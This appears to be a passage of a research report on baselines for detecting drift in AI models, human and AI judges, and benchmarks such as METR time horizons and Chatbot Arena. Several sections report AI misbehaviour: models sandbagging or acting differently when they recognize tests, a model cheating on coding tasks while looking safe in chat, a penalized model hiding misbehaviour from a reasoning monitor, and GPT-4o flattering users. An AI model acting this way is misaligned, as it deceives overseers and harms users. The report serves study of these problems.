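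Researchers can also change the test conditions by accident. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) intercepted the requests that Anthropic's command-line program sends to its Claude models. By default, the program added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools to each question. A researcher who used this program one year and queried the model directly the next would be comparing answers to two very different prompts.

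### What the record should contain

A baseline also needs the exact prompts, several answers to each prompt, the date of each answer and the rule for scoring the answers.

Several answers to each prompt are necessary because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. When Huang sent the same prompts again two to four weeks later, two Claude models gave the same answer about 98% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 86% of the time, even though the gap was two weeks at most. If a tenth of the answers changed, that would suggest a real change in either Claude model but would be normal for Luna.

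Recording the requested reasoning setting is not enough either. When Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason with low effort, it did no reasoning on 96.5% of requests.

Researchers should keep the full answers as well as the scores, just as NOAA keeps the original voltages from its gas analyzers. If the scoring rule turns out to be faulty, they can then apply a better one to the old answers. Kaplan first had a language model label each answer as acceptable or not, and later had a different model rate many of the same answers from 1 to 7.

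Outside researchers can't store the weights of most commercial models, though the weights would be the most valuable part of the record. They also can't see the system prompt or the numerical precision. They should mark such items as unknown so that later readers don't assume they stayed the same.

### How many answers are needed

Suppose researchers give 1,000 independent prompts to each of two versions of a model. The old version gives 4 harmful answers and the new one gives 9, so the rate has more than doubled, from 0.4% to 0.9%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of prompts per version, the standard error of the difference is:

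√( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* )

This comes to 0.36 percentage points, so the difference of 0.5 points is about 1.4 standard errors, well short of the usual requirement of about two. If the model had not changed and its true rate were 0.4% both times, the two counts would differ by five or more about one time in nine.

For an 80% chance of detecting a change, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives:

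*n* ≈ 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Reliably detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 prompts per version. With 1,000, the chance of detecting it is only about 28%. Larger changes need far fewer prompts, such as about 380 per version for the rise in refusals from 4% to 9% in the first section's example.

These numbers apply only if the prompts are independent. Researchers who ask 40 questions 100 times each get 4,000 answers, but they learn about only 40 questions. Rewording the questions doesn't solve the problem, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar. Kaplan found that this similarity made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large, which would raise the requirement from 4,000 answers to 12,000. Published rates of harmful behavior in models that have turned harmful after training are often below 1%. Kaplan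 concludes that most studies of these models are too small to show whether a particular model has changed.

Giving both versions the same prompts makes changes easier to detect. Suppose the new version consistently fails on the 4 prompts that the old one failed on, plus 5 others. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all five would go the same way only one time in 16. That still falls short of the usual one-in-20 standard, but it is stronger evidence than the two failure totals alone.

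### A test calibrated with known amounts of drift

Kaplan treated a set of test questions as a measuring instrument and calibrated it on models changed by different, known amounts of training. The study used two small models with published weights, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The first step was to write 60 basic questions, called stems. Thirty tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would seek more resources, access or influence than its task needed. The other 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A language model wrote six paraphrases of each stem, which gave 180 prompts per topic, but Kaplan treated only the stems as independent. A further 35 prompts were harmful requests from an existing benchmark. The language model that wrote the paraphrases also classified the answers.

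Next, in a null test, each of 40 models and settings answered every prompt twice, so any measured difference between the two sets of answers was noise. The measured rates of self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. When the classifier scored the same answers again, it changed only 1.5% of its labels. Most of the noise therefore came from variation in the models' answers, and adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

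Kaplan then created drift by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Each copy of a model was trained on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all. Kaplan compared the copies with one trained only on correct advice, because any training can change a model. Training on correct advice alone reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

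The last step was to put a bound on each finding of "no change", which might otherwise mean only that the test was too small to detect one. For example, with reasoning on, the self-interest score of a Qwen copy trained on 75% harmful answers differed by only 1.2 points from that of the copy trained on correct advice. Kaplan calculated that any real difference was probably within 3 points. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest change the same questions could reliably detect was about 6.5 to 11 points.

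A preliminary run showed that an overall score can hide a large change in one behavior. The fully harmful training lowered the overall score across seven kinds of behavior by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest worsened by about 18 points.

### Drift that reasoning hid

Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same copies with this feature on and off. The table shows how much the share of acceptable answers about self-interest changed, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

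| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seemed to resist harmful training until nearly all of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily, although the fall at 25% harmful answers was within the noise. The 3-point bound for the 75% copy therefore held only when the model reasoned first. Measured by internal activity, the 75% copy had moved about 70% of the way toward the fully harmful copy.

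In a separate experiment on the 75% copy, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) hid most of the drift, reducing the measured change from 21 points to 5. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to take effect. Kaplan checked for a more worrying possibility, that the model reasons its way to a harmful position and then conceals it in the answer, but found this pattern in fewer than 2% of answers.

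Companies often shorten a model's reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, so a baseline taken only with reasoning on could miss a change that their customers would notice. Testing both ways roughly doubles the number of answers needed, but answers without reasoning are cheap.

The finding may not hold for large commercial models, because Kaplan tested two small models and no updates by a provider. Kaplan tried most amounts of harmful training only once. Readings of the same model on different rented servers varied by up to 3 points, about as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. No test of this kind can catch a model that recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it.

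### Tracking models that people are using

Running a full set of questions every hour would cost too much for most researchers. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but it ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect model changes, using the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token before it picks one. Some providers report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" to each endpoint, an address where a provider offers a particular model, and requested a one-token reply. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, this would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

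The log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because providers process many people's requests together. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log probability over 24 readings, did the same for the next 24, and took the average size of the differences between the two sets. They flagged a change only if the result was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A difference of 1.0 means a token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

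Researchers tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Tracking time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, so an endpoint had a little less than one suspected change per year on average. Rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks had nine changes across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19, where the average rate would have produced about six.

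Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights. Publishing the weights lets anyone keep an exact copy, but it doesn't stop a hosting company from running something different under the same name. Researchers who want a stable baseline should therefore download the weights and run the model themselves.

Nobody outside the companies can confirm the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

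The method probably misses other changes. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the researchers used a much stricter threshold for the live endpoints to avoid false alarms. A change that affects only long answers might not show up in the first token. The method also works only on endpoints that report log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, 23% of endpoints did. The method is best used to decide when to run a full set of questions.

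### A model that changed under a fixed name

Some model names don't refer to a fixed version, because the provider can point them at a newer one at any time. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under such a name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in August 2026 than in June, even though Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind that name. Huang put the same moral dilemmas to the model both times, through the same client program, and compared 768 matched trials.

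With reasoning off, the order of the answer options influenced the model less in August than in June. The measure of this influence, where 1 is the strongest possible, fell from 0.176 to 0.091. A second measure, of how much the model's verdict depended on whether it was asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it, was 0.273 in both months. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned on 59% of requests in June but on none in August. By August, it had also begun to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care.

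The fall in the first measure is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain, but two larger comparisons showed falls of 41% to 48%. Huang could not identify the cause. The model's weights may well have stayed the same, because Anthropic says in its documentation that the systems around the model, such as request routing and safety classifiers, can change and produce "minor differences". Which part changed makes little difference to someone comparing answers from June and August.

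Huang recommends repeating some of the old measurements before combining data from different dates. This partly substitutes for an overlap period. It can show that the service has changed, but by then the June service is gone, so researchers can't measure anything they left out.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

When a provider announces a new version of a model, researchers can use the old one as a baseline, and the differences can be very large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers as worth accepting. Opus 5.5, released that September, accepted 10% of the same papers. The share fell from 68% to 15% between two versions of Google's Gemini on 60 papers. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in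 either comparison.

As a null test, Guo also had the same version review a set of about 24 papers again, and at most 5 papers switched between acceptance and rejection. Between the old and new versions, 15 or more switched, all in the same direction. Even when told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of those papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The two versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger. Their rankings of another 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A conference that switched versions could keep using the rankings with some care, but it would need a new acceptance threshold. Neither version is an obvious standard for judging the other. About 24% of the initial human reviews for the whole conference favored acceptance, and the conference's final decisions are not due until December 16, 2026.

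Testing the previous model can also help rule out a faulty test. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model does worse work on safety research than on other tasks. It gives the model matched coding tasks, half of them presented as safety research, and the model completes 40% of those and 60% of the others. By itself, this gap might only mean that the safety tasks were harder. But if the previous model had completed 45% of both kinds, the gap would probably be due to a change in the new model's behavior.

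This uses the same reasoning as difference-in-differences, with the previous model as the "before" measurement and the other tasks as the comparison group. It would show that the two models differ, but not why.

### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not caught the problem before the release and began withdrawing the update three days later. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch; users saw the same model name throughout.

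OpenAI did have data on how people liked the model's answers. Its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a flawed indicator of how well a chatbot serves people because people may reward an answer for flattering them.

A better baseline would have recorded how often earlier versions agreed with users who were wrong. If the previous version had endorsed 10% of a set of bad plans and the update 20%, then by the formula above, testing about 200 plans would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded it should test for behavior problems as it would for any safety risk. This suggests that OpenAI had not been doing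 so.

### Behavior that nobody thought to test

Sycophancy was already a known problem in 2025, so OpenAI could have written the questions in advance. A more serious objection to any fixed set of questions is that it can't cover behavior nobody has seen yet. For example, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access.

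The best reply is to store old models so that researchers can ask them new questions later. Guo's study depended on this. The conference papers were submitted long after Opus 4.6 came out, so nobody could have included them in a baseline in February. Guo could still get Opus 4.6's verdicts in November because Anthropic continued to offer the model.

A provider may retire a model, and Huang's results show that a version that is still available may behave differently than it once did. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a model with published weights and keeping its software and settings. For a model that works on long tasks, they would also need copies of the files, tools and websites it worked with, because the same model may act differently in a different environment.

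Researchers also can't work out which new questions to ask just by storing models. OpenAI found the new failures because people were using the model and watching what it did. A monitoring program therefore needs some open-ended observation alongside its fixed questions. When observers find a new kind of behavior, they can add questions about it without dropping the old ones, as Smith recommends for surveys. They can then put the new questions to every stored version, so a question added in 2028 could have results for models from 2026.

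## When the tests or the judges change instead of the model

Researchers who store an old model may still get different results from it later, because the people judging its answers may have become harder to please. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they are tied, or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote.

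Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of frozen models and compared each pair's votes across dates. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

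From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but voters' preferences between the models were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, with a margin of error of about 2 points. That share fell by up to 9 points during 2023, but the early votes were few and covered a small set of models.

Meanwhile, the models on the site improved greatly. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. The rejection rate alone did not show this improvement, since visitors rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

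### Ruling out other explanations

Rejections could also have risen because people asked harder questions, companies changed how they ran the models, or the website changed. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility and followed individual voters.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of frozen models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
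| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |

Answer length is a useful check because a new system prompt or output limit would usually change it. The last two rows show that the rise did not come only from new visitors with higher standards, although a "voter" is a network address, which several people may share.

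New visitors were harsher too. For each month later that a visitor arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair of models was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Using better chatbots elsewhere may have raised their standards. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

The evidence on prompts is the weakest because the public data contain no prompt text. The rise was similar among prompts that many people had sent, but there were too few votes on those prompts to rule out no change. Under one standard set of assumptions, unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole rise. Pickier voters are therefore the most likely explanation, though we can't tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had learned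 to spot more flaws.

### Correcting for the judges

Tracking each model separately on Arena would have made 17 of the 18 most frequently judged frozen models appear to have become worse. Chen and colleagues instead estimated the monthly change for each model from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that estimate from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

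Suppose the rejection rate in one model's pairs rises from 15% to 29% over ten months, while the rate in all other pairs rises by 12 percentage points. Only 2 of the 14 points are specific to that model. The other frozen models serve the same purpose as the reference gases at Mauna Loa, but only if people keep voting on them alongside the new models.

A company does not always want the corrected figure. If users now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, their growing dissatisfaction is real even though the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

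### Why comparisons last longer than verdicts

Chen and colleagues describe each voter as having a threshold, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 5. The voter picks the first answer if their threshold is 5.5 but chooses "both are bad" if it is 6.5, even though they would still prefer the first answer if forced to choose. Voters don't have to remember a standard to compare the two answers, because both are on the screen.

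AI judges can differ in the same way. In Guo's study of conference reviews, a newer Claude model accepted far fewer papers than an older one but ranked the papers similarly. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. Researchers who use an AI judge should therefore freeze the judge as well as the model they are testing.

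Comparisons can't show whether either answer is good enough. If both models in a pair got worse by the same amount, voters could still prefer the same one. Arena's voters can pick a winner or choose "both are bad", but they can't mark which of two bad answers is better. Chen and colleagues suggest asking every time which answer is better and, separately, whether it is acceptable.

### Revising a test

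Automatic scoring avoids the problem of changing human standards, but the test itself may change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this method because a single benchmark can't usefully compare models as far apart as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (2024).

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by timing people. It then fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success is:

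*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and *β* = 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work, since models are typically several times faster than people.

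In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the effect on models that it tested again:

| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
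| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the revised suite. An analyst who divided the new GPT-5 figure by the old GPT-4 figure would get 25. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, although none of the models had changed.

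METR considers the revised suite better, but says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the suite measures a slightly different quantity. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. It tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and found that the software change accounted for only a small part of the shift. It published the results from both suites so that analysts can avoid mixing them.

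### When a test runs out of range

A test can't distinguish between models that pass nearly all of it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the revised suite as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

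This matters most to people who use tests to show that a model is not yet dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) points out that low scores used to set an upper limit on what models could do. When a model passes almost every test, its scores show only its minimum ability.

Readings near the top of a test's range also depend heavily on details that would hardly matter elsewhere. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Better results on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, which moves its halfway point to shorter tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut the estimate to about 7 hours. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and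 estimated the times for the rest.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

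The update also includes more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks extend the test's range, but "useful" is an absolute verdict, like Arena's "both are bad", so it depends on the judges' standards. METR could guard against changes in those standards by keeping the designs and having later judges rescore some of them.

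METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every human time were 50% too high, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the ratios between models would still be correct. An error that affected only long tasks would not cancel out in this way.

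### Linking several tests into one scale

When a test runs out of range, researchers can connect it to a harder one through models that took both. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests this way, using a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a test is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the models' scores. METR's formula has the same form, but METR sets each task's difficulty from how long the task takes humans rather than from the models' scores.

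Here is an invented example, with *a* = 1 for both tests and the old test's difficulty set at zero:

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

Y's score on the old test gives it an ability of 2. Y scored only 27% on the new test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Z scored 73% on the new test, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, so its ability is 4. The method puts Z four units above X, although they never took the same test.

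Any error in Y's score also affects the estimate of Z's ability. If Y's developer had trained it on questions like those in the old test, and its true ability were only 1, the new test's difficulty would be 2 and Z's ability 3. Scores near the ceiling also make poor links, because a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.7 units of ability, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. The best linking models score in the middle range on both tests, and using several of them reduces the effect of one bad score.

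The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every test. That is doubtful when models improve unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

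Linking different scales can magnify the problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined estimates that convert Epoch AI's index into METR's task lengths. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurement on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps show that a converted score can't replace a measurement of that work. They don't show that the index ranks models wrongly, because the companies' work is much messier than METR's tasks.

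Equal steps on a scale of AI ability may represent unequal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example from 228 METR tasks. For AI models, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

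### Anchoring the scale to human abilities

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI against human abilities because those are "relatively fixed over time". Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine areas, such as language and creativity, each with five levels. Level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Such a scale doesn't need replacing each time models score near the top of a benchmark, and policymakers can understand it without knowing the tests behind it.

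The weakness is deciding which level AI has reached. Many areas have no suitable test, so the OECD relies on experts, whose standards may rise as those of Arena's voters did. The published ratings describe AI as of November 2024. If a later panel also re-rated some of the 2024 evidence, the OECD could distinguish progress in AI from a change in the panel.

Human abilities are not a perfectly fixed reference either. Some of the OECD's scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and people's skills may change as they use AI. The scales will also be unable to measure further progress once AI exceeds the full range of human performance.

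### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently, an observer effect that can raise or lower its score. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that some models have deliberately underperformed on tests.

Even when models behave better in tests they recognize, comparisons between versions can still be valid if both versions recognize tests equally often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations but never in a test it recognizes. If the old version recognizes 20% of tests, its measured rate is 8%. If the new version recognizes 80%, its measured rate is 2%, so it appears to have improved fourfold even though its real behavior hasn't changed. If both versions recognized 80% of tests, their measured rates would be equal, though far too low.

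Research that Kaplan reviews suggests larger models recognize tests more often, so recognition may well differ between versions. But recognition doesn't always affect behavior. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found little effect when reasoning models stated that they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiment, harmful training changed answers to the most test-like questions at least as much as answers to the other questions. Still, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

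Training can also make tests misleading without deliberate deception. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. To compare versions fairly, researchers need some tests based on real use and a record of how often each version appears to recognize that it is being tested.

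### When an indicator changes its meaning

Many developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The number of shortcuts a model mentions there is an indicator of how many it takes, but it can become unreliable if training discourages the model from mentioning them. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model during training whenever a second model detected misbehavior by reading its reasoning. The penalized model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked harmless.

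Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and openly discusses 90 of them. After training with such a penalty, it takes 150 and discusses 60. A developer who counted only the discussed shortcuts would see a fall of a third, although the total rose by half.

A baseline that relies on a model's written reasoning needs a second measurement, such as a check of the finished work, that can find shortcuts the model did not mention. It should also record whether the developer applied any training pressure to the reasoning, since two versions of the model with different training may not be comparable on this indicator.

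### When the old models are gone

Most of these corrections need old models, and companies retire them. METR retested only 14 of 33 models on its revised suite, partly because some were no longer available. It ran the new tasks on one version of GPT-4 and on OpenAI's o1-preview just before they were withdrawn. Testing a model on the newest suite shortly before its retirement takes little effort and preserves a link between old and new results.

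Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise protects the models from deletion but doesn't guarantee outsiders access to them. To run new tests on a retired model, researchers would still need Anthropic to run the model with software that can reproduce its old settings.

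Models with published weights don't depend on such promises. They made up 73 of the 106 frozen models in the Arena study. They are well suited to detecting changes in judges or tests, but they can't show how a retired commercial model would have behaved. They were also weaker on average. Voters rejected both answers 23.2% of the time when both models had published weights, compared with 13.0% for pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots. A reference set drawn only from models with published weights could therefore include too few models at the top of the scale.

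Researchers can check the judges without the old models if they have kept the prompts and answers. People in 2030 could judge the same pairs of answers that people judged in 2026, and any difference in their verdicts would come from the judges. Chen and colleagues consider this a stricter check than using frozen models, which still have to answer new prompts. Saved answers also take up little space, and no company can withdraw them.

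## Baselines for news, text and public trust

Researchers can show a model's saved answers to new judges at any time, but AI's effect on what people read and believe is harder to measure because AI text mixes with everything else in the information ecosystem. Each part of that ecosystem needs its own indicator: the people and organizations that produce news and other content, the channels that carry it, and the audiences who decide what to believe and trust.

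| Part | Possible indicator | Record from before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces what | Share of web pages that AI wrote or edited | Good, in web archives |
| How it reaches people | Share of adults who get news each week from television, social media or a chatbot | Good for older sources, patchy for what social media showed people |
| What people believe | Share who know basic facts, such as where to vote | Scattered polls |
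| What people trust | Share who trust most news most of the time | Good, in long-running surveys |

### More fears than measurements

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Carnegie Endowment workshop mentioned in the first section and reviews 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the information ecosystem. Just over a third raised concerns that it would undermine democratic decisions, but only nine claimed to measure any impact. Those nine were one-off surveys or experiments, for example on whether people could tell AI content from human work. Such studies can show that a fake fools people in a laboratory, but not that a country's voters are worse informed than they used to be.

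The workshop settled on four questions that a serious study has to answer:

1. Which methods can reliably detect that AI generated something?
2. What is the baseline?
3. Is the system under study controlled or sprawling?
4. What else influences the system, and how can the study account for it?

AI's effects are harder to trace across a whole society than in a more controlled setting such as a hospital. Hospital staff can log each use of AI, and patient records show what happened next. Courts also keep records, and they could ask everyone involved in a case to declare any use of AI, which would largely remove the need to detect it. After a hurricane, officials can count how many people stayed despite an evacuation order, but some never received the order and others could not afford to leave. Researchers would struggle to show that a particular AI-generated post kept anyone at home.

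A baseline is easier to measure with a narrow question than a broad one. Researchers cannot directly measure whether AI is eroding democracy, but they could ask voters what information they consulted and whether the polling place it listed was correct.

Scams are one of the easier cases because fraud is illegal and costs money, so records of losses predate generative AI. A rise in losses would not show that AI caused it, but investigators could separately count cases in which a scammer faked the voice or face of someone the victim knew, since the victim can usually ask that person afterwards whether the recording was real.

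Researchers need two baselines for unreliable scientific papers. The first is how many there were before AI, which they could estimate from databases of retracted papers and, if journals cooperated, from rejected submissions. The second is how much people trusted scientific papers, which requires repeated surveys. With only the first, researchers could show that bad papers had become more common but not that trust had changed. Retraction counts are also prone to instrument drift. If journals start checking papers more carefully, retractions will rise even if the papers are no worse.

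Lai and colleagues found no usable baseline for propaganda and disinformation campaigns. Investigators have published many case studies, but not in a form that shows how common or how large such campaigns were before AI.

### Counting excess words

Scientific writing has an excellent baseline because databases hold millions of dated abstracts. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) used 15.1 million of them from 2010 to 2024. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delves" and "crucial", so the study looked for words that had become more common than earlier years would predict. It adapted this method from the study of excess deaths, which compares deaths during a pandemic with the number that earlier years would predict.

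Their preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the exact rule. If *f* is the share of a year's abstracts that contain a word, the expected share in 2024 is:

*q* = *f*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × (*f*₂₀₂₂ − *f*₂₀₂₁)

If the word was becoming less common, *q* is simply its 2022 share, which keeps the estimate cautious. The excess is the observed share in 2024, *p*, minus the expected share:

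*δ* = *p* − *q*

Suppose a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022. If that trend continued, it would appear in 13% in 2024. If it actually appeared in 18%, the excess is 5 percentage points, so AI probably helped write at least 5% of abstracts. This is a lower bound because it leaves out AI-assisted abstracts that don't contain the word or would have contained it anyway. The actual excess for the word "potential" was 5.2 points.

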